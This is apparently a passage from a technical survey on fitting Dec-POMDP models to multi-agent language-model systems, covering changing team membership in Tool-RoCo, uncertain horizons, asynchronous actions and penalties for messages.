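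A standard Dec-POMDP has a fixed set of agents. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *Tool-RoCo* (2025), a test of language models that control robots, agents can activate or disconnect one another during a task, so the paper uses a Dec-POMDP whose set of agents changes over time. If the largest possible team is known, a standard Dec-POMDP can also represent this by recording in the state which agents are active and ignoring the actions of the others. Only 7.09% of the models' tool calls managed teammates, and 96.42% of those activated an agent rather than disconnecting one. Cross-play is harder to accommodate because the planner does not choose the policy of a partner from another developer.

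Chen and colleagues assume a known horizon of two to four turns. The students in the construction study could leave whenever they wished, and their decision depended on how the robot behaved. A discount factor can represent a constant chance of stopping, but in this case the modeller would have to include the person's patience in the state.

The standard model assumes that all agents act in simultaneous steps, but the household agents choose actions at different times, and one action can last for many simulator steps. To represent this, the model needs either very short steps, which lengthen the horizon, or actions of varying duration.

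**Communication penalties.** The model has no penalty for messages unless the modeller adds one. Chen and colleagues instead give a small reward for useful messages in several tasks. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, penalise redundant turns and overlong messages in a team that writes documents and code. When they removed the penalty, the writing team took 10.6 turns on average instead of 8.3, and its quality score fell from 98.7% to 96.1%. The paper gives few details of its training, so these figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect.
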